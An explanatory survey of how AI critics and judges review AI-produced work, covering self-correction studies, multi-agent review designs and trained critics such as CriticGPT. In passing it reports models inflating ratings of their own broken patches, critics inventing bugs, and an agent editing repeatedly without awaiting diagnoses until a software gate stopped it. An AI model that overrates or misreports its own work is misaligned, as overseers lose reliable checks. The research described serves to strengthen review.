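# How several AI critics and a separate judge review AI-produced work

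## The roles in a review workflow, and why self-checking falls short

In an AI review workflow, some AI systems look for faults in another AI system's work before anyone uses it. The work may be a computer program, a research report, a contract draft or a mathematical proof. The systems are usually large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to write prose and code. One model often fills several roles, with different instructions and material for each, so it helps to define the roles rather than the models.

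A review workflow has four roles. The *producer* makes the work and revises it. A *critic* looks for faults and reports them. The *judge* decides which reported faults are real, or whether the work as a whole passes. The *approver* is the person who must consent before the work is used, or a rule that a person has set in advance. All four follow a *specification*, a written statement of what the work must do, which is settled before the producer starts.

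| Role | Receives | Returns | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The specification; later, the faults it has to fix | The work, then revised versions | The work |
| Critic | The work, and usually the specification | A list of reported faults | Only its own report |
| Judge | The work, the specification and the critics' reports | A ruling on each fault, or a pass or fail | Which faults stand |
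| Approver | The work and the judge's ruling | Consent or refusal | Whether the work goes into use |

The last column matters most. A critic that can rewrite the code turns into a second producer, and nobody has checked its changes.

Sources use different names for these roles. Many call the critic a "reviewer" and the judge a "meta-reviewer", "coordinator" or "adjudicator". In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a scheme called MARS, in which three reviewers each return an accept or reject decision, a confidence score and their reasons. A meta-reviewer then reads the reviews alongside the proposed solution and makes a single decision, adding suggestions if it rejects the solution. Only the author agent makes revisions. Qiu and Gill's own scheme also has a "critic", but it examines and challenges the reviewer's report while the code stays frozen.

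### Counting what a critic finds

A *finding* is one reported fault, with its location in the work and the evidence for it. A finding that describes no real fault is a *false alarm*.

Suppose a program contains 10 real faults, and a critic returns 8 findings, of which 6 are real. *Precision* is the share of findings that are real, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the critic found, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Someone wastes time on the two false alarms, and four faults go undetected. Either number is easy to raise alone. A critic that reports only the one fault it has proved scores 100% on precision but 10% on recall, while a critic that flags every line has high recall but low precision. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

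In ordinary work nobody knows how many faults there are, so nobody can compute recall. Experimenters solve this by planting errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five in each of 30 pieces of work (short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM from Anthropic, review them. In a fresh session, the model returned an average of 4.5 findings per piece, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Precision was 31.5% and recall 27.1%, far below the round numbers above. The precision figure is probably slightly too low, because a finding that describes a real fault nobody planted counts as a false alarm.

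### A refund function

A shop asks an AI system for a function that pays refunds. The specification has four requirements:

- **R1.** Refund only within 30 days of payment.
- **R2.** Never refund more than the customer paid, counting earlier partial refunds.
- **R3.** Log every refund.
- **R4.** Reject unknown orders and change nothing.

The AI's draft compares each refund with the price of the order, but it ignores earlier partial refunds. Suppose a customer gets $60 back on a $100 order on Monday and asks for another $60 on Tuesday. Each request is below $100, so the draft pays both, and the shop has refunded $120. A useful finding would point to the line with the comparison, give the two refunds as evidence and cite R2.

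This fault is easy to miss because the draft does check the amount, and the check works for any single refund. If the producer writes its own test, it may well try a $120 refund on a $100 order, see the function reject it, and report that R2 holds.

### Asking the producer to check itself

The simplest approach is to have the producer critique its own work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) does this with three prompts to one model. The model first writes a draft. It then gives feedback on the draft, which should be specific (naming the phrase or line at fault) and actionable (proposing a change). Finally, it revises the draft using that feedback. The second and third steps repeat up to four times, with all earlier drafts and feedback included in the prompt.

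Refinement improved results by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of preference comparisons, against 25.4% for its first attempts, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In mathematics, GPT-4 barely improved, going from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, where ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The maths gain rose above five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

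So the method did well when a reader could see from the text alone how to improve it, and badly when someone had to notice an error. Reviewing the refund function depends on noticing errors.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model tries to fix its answer without an answer key, test results, help from a person or any other outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review and to 89.0% after two. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix an incorrect one.

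Huang and colleagues gave two main reasons why earlier work had reported gains. Some experiments had used the answer key as the judge to decide when to stop, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% under this setup. Other experiments had started from a weak first prompt. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks asks for text that includes a long list of given concepts, and the feedback prompt stated this requirement more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

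The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that self-review does next to nothing for mathematics, or does harm.

### Reasoning models

These findings are about models from 2023. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, with many remarks such as "wait, let me check". Those remarks don't necessarily mean that the models can reliably find their own mistakes.

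Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured the effect of self-checking in 3,427 worked solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They marked every point at which a model reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the checks that followed left the answer unchanged, and those that corrected a wrong answer made up less than 2% in most cases. The working after the first answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in two open models. DeepSeek-R1 repaired five failed answers by checking after it had answered, but it fixed only their formatting. QwQ repaired none and made three correct answers wrong.

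There is also evidence that models can correct themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the middle of models' working, and every model tested showed some ability to recover. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a first answer, which leaves out any slip a model caught before then. *FoE* (2026), a study of where errors arise in long reasoning, is consistent with this explanation. It inserted a prompt that signalled an error. While the model was still on its first solution, it made a true correction in 67.1% of cases; in later solutions, it mostly made false corrections or refused to correct. Reasoning models do seem to correct themselves while they are working something out, but they rarely overturn an answer once they have settled on it, and a finished draft is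 such an answer.

### Cannot see it, or does not look

A producer may miss its own fault because it lacks the ability to see the fault, or because it has the ability but fails to use it on its own work. In the first case, a producer that misread R2 once may misread it again. Showing the same work to the same model as if it came from someone else helps only in the second case.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. He defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

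blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own output has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Those models could evidently detect most of the errors but did not correct them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. For reasoning models, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative.

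These errors were planted, though. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them back to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That range is a lower bound on what they could have caught, but a model may still be unable to detect most of its natural mistakes, however they are presented.

For finished code, the most direct evidence comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models to write patches (small code changes) for real software issues and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct, then ran tests to learn which patches worked. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92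 when it did so in the reply after the patch, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Models that rated patches in the same conversation inflated their ratings mainly for the broken ones, where inflation does the most harm.

Two further results from Khullar and colleagues narrow down the cause. Telling the model outright "you wrote this" had little effect; what counted was that the patch sat in the model's own part of the conversation. And a larger budget for reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. Their ten models went up to GPT-5, which newer systems have overtaken, so the sizes may have changed. (A separate bias, self-preference, makes models rate their own output too highly even against other work.)

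A fresh session helps less than those figures suggest when the task is to list faults rather than give a score. In Song's experiment, a single review in the session that had produced the work reached an F1 of 27.1%, and a review in a fresh session reached 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the old session was clearly worse, at 21.7%, and had lower precision because it added mostly noise. The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session also clearly beat the single self-review. Song withdrew that claim after finding one run of self-reviews whose records he could not verify, and the remaining records don't include raw model output either. The fresh session also never saw the original request, so the comparison changes two things at once.

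Qiu and Gill found no gain from review on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Their model solved 77% of 105 tasks whether it had no review, *Self-Refine* or one separate reviewer. Separating the critic from the producer removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it does not give the critic any knowledge that the producer lacked.

Anthropic's system for long programming jobs uses one agent to generate work and another to evaluate it. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic separated the roles because agents tend to overrate their own results, especially on matters of taste such as visual design.

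### Older forms of separate checking

Having someone other than the author check the work is a much older idea than AI. Programmers ask a colleague who did not write the code to read it before they add it to the shared version. Journals send a paper to scientists who did not run the experiment. In accounting and banking, the rule is called *separation of duties*. The clerk who enters a payment may not also release it. These customs rest on the assumption that even honest, competent authors are poor judges of their own work.

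Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that software can apply such rules more strictly than people do. A reviewer in anonymous review can still guess who wrote the paper, but an AI agent with no function for opening a document cannot open it, whatever its instructions. In his document-writing system, one agent checks claims against the sources, and another judges the argument without access to them. He observed 474 tasks using a single family of models and no control group, so his evidence illustrates the design more than it tests it. The analogy to human review is also imperfect, because a human reviewer has a different education from the author, while a fresh session of the same model has the same training.

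The current interest in AI review comes from the volume of work to be reviewed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) starts from the observation that LLMs now produce code, documents and analyses faster than people can review them. Anthropic says the number of changes merged into its shared code each day grew more than tenfold. People's time for reading code does not grow at that rate, so either some changes are merged unread or a machine does part of the reading.

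## How producer, critics and judge are connected

Once AI systems do part of the reviewing, someone has to decide what each system sends to the others and when the work may change. The simplest design has a single critic. Larger designs add more critics, a judge, or a second critic that examines the first one's report. These can cost more than ten times as much, and they don't always produce better work.

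### One critic, or several side by side

When there is one critic, the producer sends it the draft and the specification, the critic returns its findings, and the producer edits the draft once. Nobody rules on the findings, so the producer decides which to act on, and nobody else reads the edited version.

A single critic's review also varies a lot between runs. Qiu and Gill note that one reviewer can approve everything without checking, or flag many small points and miss the real problem. An obvious remedy is to run several critics on the same draft, without showing them each other's reports, and pool their findings.

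Pooling critics' findings can raise recall, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose two critics each find 6 of 10 faults and raise 2 false alarms. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they find 84% of the faults instead of 60%. If none of the false alarms coincide, there are 4 in total, and precision falls from 75% to about 68%. But if both critics miss the same faults, recall stays at 60%.

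In practice, a second review finds far fewer additional errors than it would if the reviews' misses were unrelated. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 30 pieces of work from his earlier experiment, which contained 150 planted errors, once or twice each in fresh sessions. One review found 52.9% of the errors. Two found 62.0%, compared with the 78% or so expected if their misses were unrelated. False alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per piece, and F1 fell from 37.6% to 26.3%. Part of that fall occurs because Song counts repeat reports of the same error against precision. Without the duplicates, F1 calculated from his averages still falls from about 41% to about 35%.

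(The earlier experiment gave a single fresh review an F1 of only 28.6%. The reviews had not improved in the meantime. Song had changed the program that matches findings to planted errors, mainly so that it could cope with Korean word endings. Scores of this kind depend heavily on the matching, and only comparisons within one experiment are safe.)

*SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for code review, had the opposite result. It ran a review tool several times on the same code change, then used one more LLM call to merge the reports. F1 rose, mainly through higher recall. The merging call probably explains much of the difference. In Song's experiment every finding from both reviews counted, whereas a merging model can act as a simple judge by removing duplicates and dropping weak findings.

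### Specialists under a coordinator

Instead of giving every critic the same task, a workflow can give each one a subject. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a large system of this kind, which the internet infrastructure company uses for its own software. A review starts when an engineer opens a *merge request*, a proposal to add a change to the shared code:

1. The system strips out files that need no review, such as most machine-generated code, and sorts the change by size and risk.
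2. A coordinator agent starts up to seven specialists at the same time. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's written engineering rules, and the instruction files that guide AI coding agents.
3. Each specialist works in its own session. It reads the parts of the change that concern it, searches the rest of the code if it needs to, and returns its findings in a fixed format. Each finding carries a severity: critical, warning or suggestion.
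4. The coordinator merges duplicates, moves misplaced findings and drops speculative ones. When it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code itself.
5. The coordinator posts one comment and a decision.

The fixed format lets the system apply simple rules to the findings. Any critical finding blocks the change. A single warning doesn't, but if several warnings suggest a pattern, the system withdraws an earlier approval. Engineers can override the result. Cloudflare gives the coordinator its most capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, because it considers judging seven reports the hardest job in the system. The specialists run on cheaper models.

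Few changes need all seven. A change of up to 10 lines goes to the coordinator and one general reviewer, at an average cost of $0.20. A change of up to 100 lines goes to four agents, at $0.67. Larger changes, and any change to files that look security-related, go to the full set, at $1.68.

When the engineer pushes a fix, the coordinator receives its own last comment and the status of each earlier finding. It leaves out fixed findings but must repeat open ones, even if they haven't changed. It accepts a reply of "won't fix". If the engineer disagrees with a finding, the coordinator reads the argument and either drops the finding or defends it. The rule about repeating open findings guards against forgetting, in which a model stops mentioning a fault that nobody has fixed. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested LLMs on code review over several rounds, lists forgetting as one of their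 errors.

In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. The average cost was $1.19 per review, or about $3.25 per merge request, because most requests were reviewed more than once. The system is therefore fast and cheap enough for daily use. It is much less clear how well it finds faults, because Cloudflare doesn't report how many of its 159,103 findings (about 1.2 per review) were real or how many faults it missed. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but by its own counts, the code quality reviewer's share was 8.6%.

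These figures also do not show that specialists are better than one well-instructed critic. Cloudflare first tried a single crude prompt, which returned many vague and mistaken comments. The new system changed the instructions, models, filtering and judging all at once, so any of these could explain the improvement.

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared Hydra Reviewer, in which 18 agents each look at one aspect of code quality, with a single agent whose prompt combined all 18 agents' instructions. Both used GPT-4o-mini and reviewed 328 changes to Java programs. The single agent's comments were fully accurate in 55.8% of cases, compared with 48.6% for the 18 agents, and it used 1,610 tokens (word pieces) per change instead of 47,222.

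A second pair of systems gave a more mixed result. Specialist agents, each with one analysis tool, produced fully accurate comments in 74.9% of cases, against 63.6% for a single agent that had all the tools. But the single agent asked for an improvement to the code in 97.8% of its comments, compared with 79.6% for the specialists. The single agent again used far fewer tokens, about a tenth as many as the specialists.

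Other LLMs did the scoring in Li and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model. More importantly, the scores covered only the comments each system wrote, not the faults it missed. The results therefore don't test the main argument for specialists, which is that they find more of the faults.

### Independent critics and a judge that can return the work

In Cloudflare's system, a person usually makes the fix. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for exam-style questions that instead returns the work to the AI that produced it, called the author. As in the version that Qiu and Gill tested, each reviewer sends a decision, a confidence score and its reasons to the judge, called the meta-reviewer. The reviewers work separately and see the author's working as well as its answer, and they must identify the error when they reject an answer. If the judge rejects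 the answer, the author revises it and the reviewers start again.

The author sees only the judge's ruling, not the individual reviews. Wang and colleagues explain that direct discussion with every reviewer would use many more tokens, and that an author given several overlapping or contradictory reports would have to sort them out instead of revising.

In one of their examples, the author had to find the weight of the last of four dogs. It correctly worked out that this dog weighed 22 times as much as the first, which weighed 10 pounds according to the question. But it then set the last dog's weight to 10 pounds and worked backwards. One reviewer pointed out that the first dog's weight no longer matched the question. The other rejected the answer but gave only a vague reason. The judge passed the usable part of this feedback to the author, which then arrived at 220 pounds.

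The judge also has to know how much weight to give each review. LLMs tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it, so Wang and colleagues calculate a second figure from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words:

confidence = exp( (1/N) × Σ log P(tₖ) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the review, and P(tₖ) is the probability of the k-th token. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a three-token review with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.74. This measures how predictable the wording was, which is related to being right about a fault but is not the same thing. Wang and colleagues regard estimating confidence as an unsolved problem.

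MARS is designed to use less computation than *multi-agent debate*, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Each agent in a debate reads every other agent's answer in every round, which takes 20 readings per round for five agents and 90 for ten. In MARS, the producer sends its draft to each reviewer and the judge, each reviewer sends a review to the judge, and the judge sends one ruling back to the producer. This takes 8 readings for five agents and 18 for ten.

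On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.3% with MARS and 47.5% with debate, and MARS used 7,903 tokens per question instead of 17,083. Without review, the same model scored 43.3% using 677 tokens, so MARS added five points but used almost twelve times as many tokens. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, it raised the score from 96.0% to 98.0% and used about nine times as many tokens. Each score is an average of three runs of 100 questions, so the small differences between MARS and debate mean little.

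A judge that can reject answers can also do damage, because rejecting a correct answer steers the author towards a wrong one. Wang and colleagues prompt the author to keep its answer when it disagrees, but they cannot guarantee that it will. They saw this problem when they gave the reviewers personalities, such as "conservative" and "aggressive". Scores fell for all five models on both GPQA and GSM8K, partly because aggressive reviewers criticised correct answers and confused the judge.

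### A critic that has to defend its review

Adversarial Review, Qiu and Gill's scheme, pairs the reviewer with an opponent instead of using a judge. The opponent sees the same material, rejects findings it considers spurious and names faults the reviewer missed. Qiu and Gill call it the critic, but "challenger" is less confusing, since the reviewer is already a critic of the work.

```
producer writes version 1
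repeat, up to the limit on versions:          # outer loop
    reviewer reads the work and writes a review
    challenger checks the review
    rounds = 1
    while challenger disagrees and rounds < 5:  # inner loop: no edits
        reviewer answers with a revised review
        challenger checks the revised review
        rounds = rounds + 1
    if rounds = 1 and challenger agrees
       and the review lists no faults:
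        accept the work and stop              # first-pass acceptance
    producer edits the work, using the latest review
```

Work is accepted only if the reviewer finds no problems in its first review and the challenger agrees at once. If they argue and then settle on approval, the work still goes through another cycle, because Qiu and Gill don't consider work ready if it needed discussion. The five-round cap keeps the cost down. Agreement between the two replaces a judge's ruling, so the method works only if they agree for good reasons. In one test they agreed without good reasons, which Qiu and Gill call false consensus.

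The scheme was compared with simpler ones on 105 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role, and hidden tests determined whether a program was correct.

| Arrangement | Agents | All 105 tasks | 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| *Self-Refine* | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers, pooled | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
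| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

(The running text of the paper has higher figures for MARS, 85% and 43 hard tasks. They conflict with its own results table and with its claim of a five-point lead over MARS.)

Adversarial Review solved 91 of 105 tasks, MARS 86 and the unreviewed model 81, but 105 tasks are too few to establish much of this ranking. The 95% margin of error on a 77% pass rate is about eight percentage points either way, so the five-task lead over MARS could easily be luck. The ten-task lead over the unreviewed model is more suggestive, but a test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. All the methods attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Eight of the ten extra tasks were hard ones; the unreviewed model had already solved 46 of the 48 easier tasks.

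Qiu and Gill also designed the protocol on LiveCodeBench, adding each step to address a weakness in the previous one, so their results on that benchmark are a poor guide to how well the finished protocol works elsewhere. They tested only one model, so it is unclear whether a stronger or weaker one would benefit as much.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, is a better test. Adversarial Review resolved 75.2% of them, MARS 72.6% and the unreviewed model 71.6%. Adversarial Review resolved 18 more issues than the unreviewed model and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. If their results are treated as separate samples, two equally good methods would differ by at least 18 issues about one time in five.

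Planning is also a confound in this comparison and may account for some of the gain. Under Adversarial Review, the agent first wrote a plan that set out the root cause and the alternatives, and had it reviewed before changing any code. MARS and the unreviewed model had no such step.

Two of the issues show how the challenger can help or harm the result. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, clearing a chart also wiped its settings for which labels to show. The unreviewed model and MARS wrote patches of 45 and 50 lines that restored the settings afterwards, and both failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first, but the challenger caught it. The resulting patch, of about 20 lines, stopped the code from wiping the settings, and it passed.

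The other issue was a request for one new option in the astronomy library Astropy. Without review, the model added it in 24 lines and passed the tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a related function separately, and the challenger did not object that this was outside the request. The producer then wrote extra code for that case, removed an existing setting, and failed the tests.

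### Why the work stays frozen during review

Adversarial Review forbids edits while the reviewer and the challenger are still arguing. Without this rule, one critic could report that the refund function's comparison ignores earlier refunds, and the producer could rewrite that part immediately. A second critic, still reading the old version, might then report a problem in a line that no longer exists. If the rewrite also broke the 30-day limit, neither critic would have seen the error. And if the first critic was wrong, the producer would have changed working code based on one agent's report, before anyone could object.

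For the same reason, approval of one version doesn't carry over to the next. An edit can break something that worked. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) measured how often this happens when LLMs apply a series of follow-up instructions to their own code. On a set of basic Python problems, the share of programs that worked fell from 82.2% to 53.9% by the last instruction. The loss ranged from 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The instructions were typical developer requests, not review findings, but the risk is probably similar.

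Freezing the work keeps the producer's edits from interfering with the review. The producer also needs up-to-date findings, because it can go on editing long after the old ones have stopped describing the work. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Procedura* with an AI agent that writes programs for 3D models of machines. In the agent's refinement stage, a separate critic compares pictures of the current model with a reference image and lists the defects by priority. The agent then makes a repair.

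Without enforcement, the agent made 15 edits based on 2 diagnoses. Lin and colleagues therefore added a gate to the software that blocks the editing tools after each edit until there is a new diagnosis. The critic only diagnoses pictures made after the last change. With the gate in place, the ratio of edits to diagnoses stayed at about one to one.

The gate is part of the program, so it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. It also allows only one change between diagnoses, which makes the effect of each edit visible. But this is slow, because ten defects need at least ten diagnoses. In one example, a model of an armoured buggy, the number of serious defects fell from 4 to 3 to 2 before the budget ran out.

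It is still unclear whether the gate improves the result. Removing the whole refinement stage lowered the average quality score on 36 objects from 0.828 to 0.800, but Lin and colleagues report no quality score for refinement without the gate. The scores also come from Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same LLM that built the objects.

### When to stop

Any workflow that returns work for revision needs a rule for ending the loop. The most natural rule is to stop when the work passes. MARS stops when the judge accepts the work, and Adversarial Review stops after a first pass that finds no problems. The rule in Adversarial Review depends on critics reporting nothing when the work is sound, and many critics report problems anyway. A single review in Song's experiment raised about five false alarms per piece of work, and a critic like that would rarely return an empty report, however good the work was.

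A severity threshold makes the rule more practical. Cloudflare's coordinator approves a change when the only findings are suggestions. Procedura's agent may finish when the critic reports no high-priority defect. Procedura's software also prevents the agent from declaring success while any visible part is disconnected from the rest, which it can measure without an LLM.

A cap on rounds ends the review when no verdict arrives. Wang and colleagues set it at two for MARS to save time and money, not because they had found two to be best. Systems differ in what happens at the cap. In MARS, the author revises once more after the last rejection, and that revision becomes the final answer although no reviewer has read it. Under Qiu and Gill's instructions for everyday use, the question goes to the user if the reviewer and the challenger still disagree after seven rounds. Cloudflare also caps time.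 Most specialists get five minutes and the whole group gets 25, after which the system cancels whatever is still running.

The third kind of rule ends the process when another round no longer brings a gain. Procedura's agent may give up if several edits fail to shorten the list of defects. A similar rule for critics would compare the real faults another round finds with the false alarms it adds.

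In one version of Song's experiment, a critic reviewed the work and then wrote questions about it. A fresh session answered them on the author's behalf, and another fresh critic reviewed the work with the questions and answers in hand. The second round found 0.37 more planted errors per piece but added 3.24 false alarms, or nearly nine for each real error. In half of the pieces, it found no new real errors. Overall, F1 dropped from 37.6% to 30.3%. Song's explanation is that a critic told to find new errors will report some, whether or not any are left. The questions and answers also distracted the second critic. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings criticised the answers instead of the work, and explicitly telling the critic not to do this helped only a little.

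Such a round can still be worthwhile where missing a fault would do far more harm than spending time dismissing nine false alarms. For most work, Song's figures are a reason not to review the same version twice. They are weaker evidence about reviewing a *revised* version, because nobody edited the work between his two rounds. Judging by the *CodeChat-Eval* results, a revision may contain new faults, which only another review can catch.

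Performance can become less reliable when reviews run for many rounds. *From Static to Dynamic* followed code reviews for up to ten rounds. Most models performed fairly steadily up to the fourth round, then became erratic or declined as the history grew longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 started strongly but fell sharply in the tenth round. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 followed a similar pattern.

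### When more agents stop helping

Adding agents has a drawback even when each one is competent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gave every design the same total number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average. Four agents would have about 1,200 each, and they use some of those on messages to each other. The most elaborate design needed 44.3 turns per task, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. With more than three or four agents, each had too few tokens left for reasoning.

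Review suffers less from this than joint work does, because independent critics don't need to communicate with each other. A company can also raise the budget, and the limit is then how much the next critic contributes. The evidence on this is mixed. On GPQA, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the number of agents, and *SWR-Bench* found that merging several reviews improved results. On LiveCodeBench, a second reviewer brought no improvement over the first. Hydra Reviewer's 18 agents did worse than a single agent and used 29 times as many tokens.

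The arrangements that gained from extra critics all had a step that sorted the findings before the producer acted on them: a judge in MARS, a merging call in *SWR-Bench*, and a challenger in Adversarial Review. The two pooled reviewers on LiveCodeBench had no such step, and neither did Song's. A filter doesn't guarantee a gain, though, because Hydra Reviewer also has a final step that filters and summarises. The pattern comes from a few experiments with different models and tasks, but it suggests adding a filter before adding a third or fourth critic.

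How much a review helps also depends on the work. A critic has little to find in an easy task, and on a narrow one it may suggest changes that nobody wanted, as in the Astropy case. Qiu and Gill propose a version of their scheme that starts a review only when the producer is uncertain or the change touches high-risk code. Cloudflare already does something similar, assigning each change to a review tier based only on its size and the names of its files. About 60% of its reviews in the first month still needed the full set of specialists.

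## What makes a critic find real faults

A judge can discard false findings, but it isn't meant to look for faults that every critic missed, so the result depends heavily on the critics. The simplest way to make a critic find more faults is to tell it to report everything, but it will then also report more false ones. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that code review agents designed to catch every hidden issue can produce so many spurious findings that the real ones are hard to spot. Counting only the issues such an agent resolves makes it look better than it is.

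### Training critics on planted bugs

OpenAI's researchers encountered this trade-off early. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues collected human-written critiques of short summaries and trained a model to imitate them. Paid workers then looked for faults in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults, and the largest increase was in minor ones.

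More findings need not mean more real ones, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Workers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The people who had planted the flaws judged valid 71% of the findings workers made with the critiques and 73% of those made without them. Recall therefore rose with almost no loss of precision, probably because a person chose which of the model's critiques to keep.

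Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could describe the flaws. The models seemed to detect flaws they did not describe, and larger models did not clearly close the gap. A critic's failure to report any flaws is therefore weaker evidence of sound work than it appears to be.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code, and from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model, and most of its training data came from bugs that people had planted:

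1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, edits in a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in review.
2. The contractor checks that the bug is hard to find. An existing LLM critic should miss it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by LLMs and one made from the contractor's own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it left out anything serious, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall.
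4. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the overall ratings, and the critic then trains to score well with it.

A planted bug makes a critique easier to rate. A rater may not be able to tell whether an obscure claim about unfamiliar code is true, and will find it even harder to notice what the critique left out. If the code contains a known bug, the rater can at least check whether the critique found it. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to check for, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

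CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made on its own. The contractors normally rated ChatGPT's answers and were not the best reviewers available. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors fell behind mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

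The critics that caught the most bugs also invented the most. CriticGPT made up fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but many more than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, deleting some comments and adding others, were more thorough than contractors working alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, so their main contribution was to reduce the number of invented bugs.

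McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

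To adjust the trade-off without retraining the critic, McAleese and colleagues added a search. Each comment has to begin with a quotation from the code. The program forces the critic to start a quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model likes best, and repeats until it has produced 28 critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

score = reward + λ × (number of quoted passages).

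A critique's score is its reward plus λ for each passage it quotes. Suppose one critique has a reward of 2.0 and quotes three passages, while a longer one has a reward of 1.2 and quotes five. At λ = 0.5 they score 3.5 and 3.7, so the longer one wins, but at λ = 0.2 they score 2.6 and 2.2, so the shorter one does. With a higher λ, the critic finds more real bugs but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best, and they describe the rate of invented bugs as still "quite high". Their programs were also short, with no other files for the critic to consult, and planted bugs differ from the ones LLMs make naturally.

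### Which findings are worth reporting

The right balance depends on what a mistake costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI later built for daily use, and give a formula for the value of showing a finding to a developer:

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

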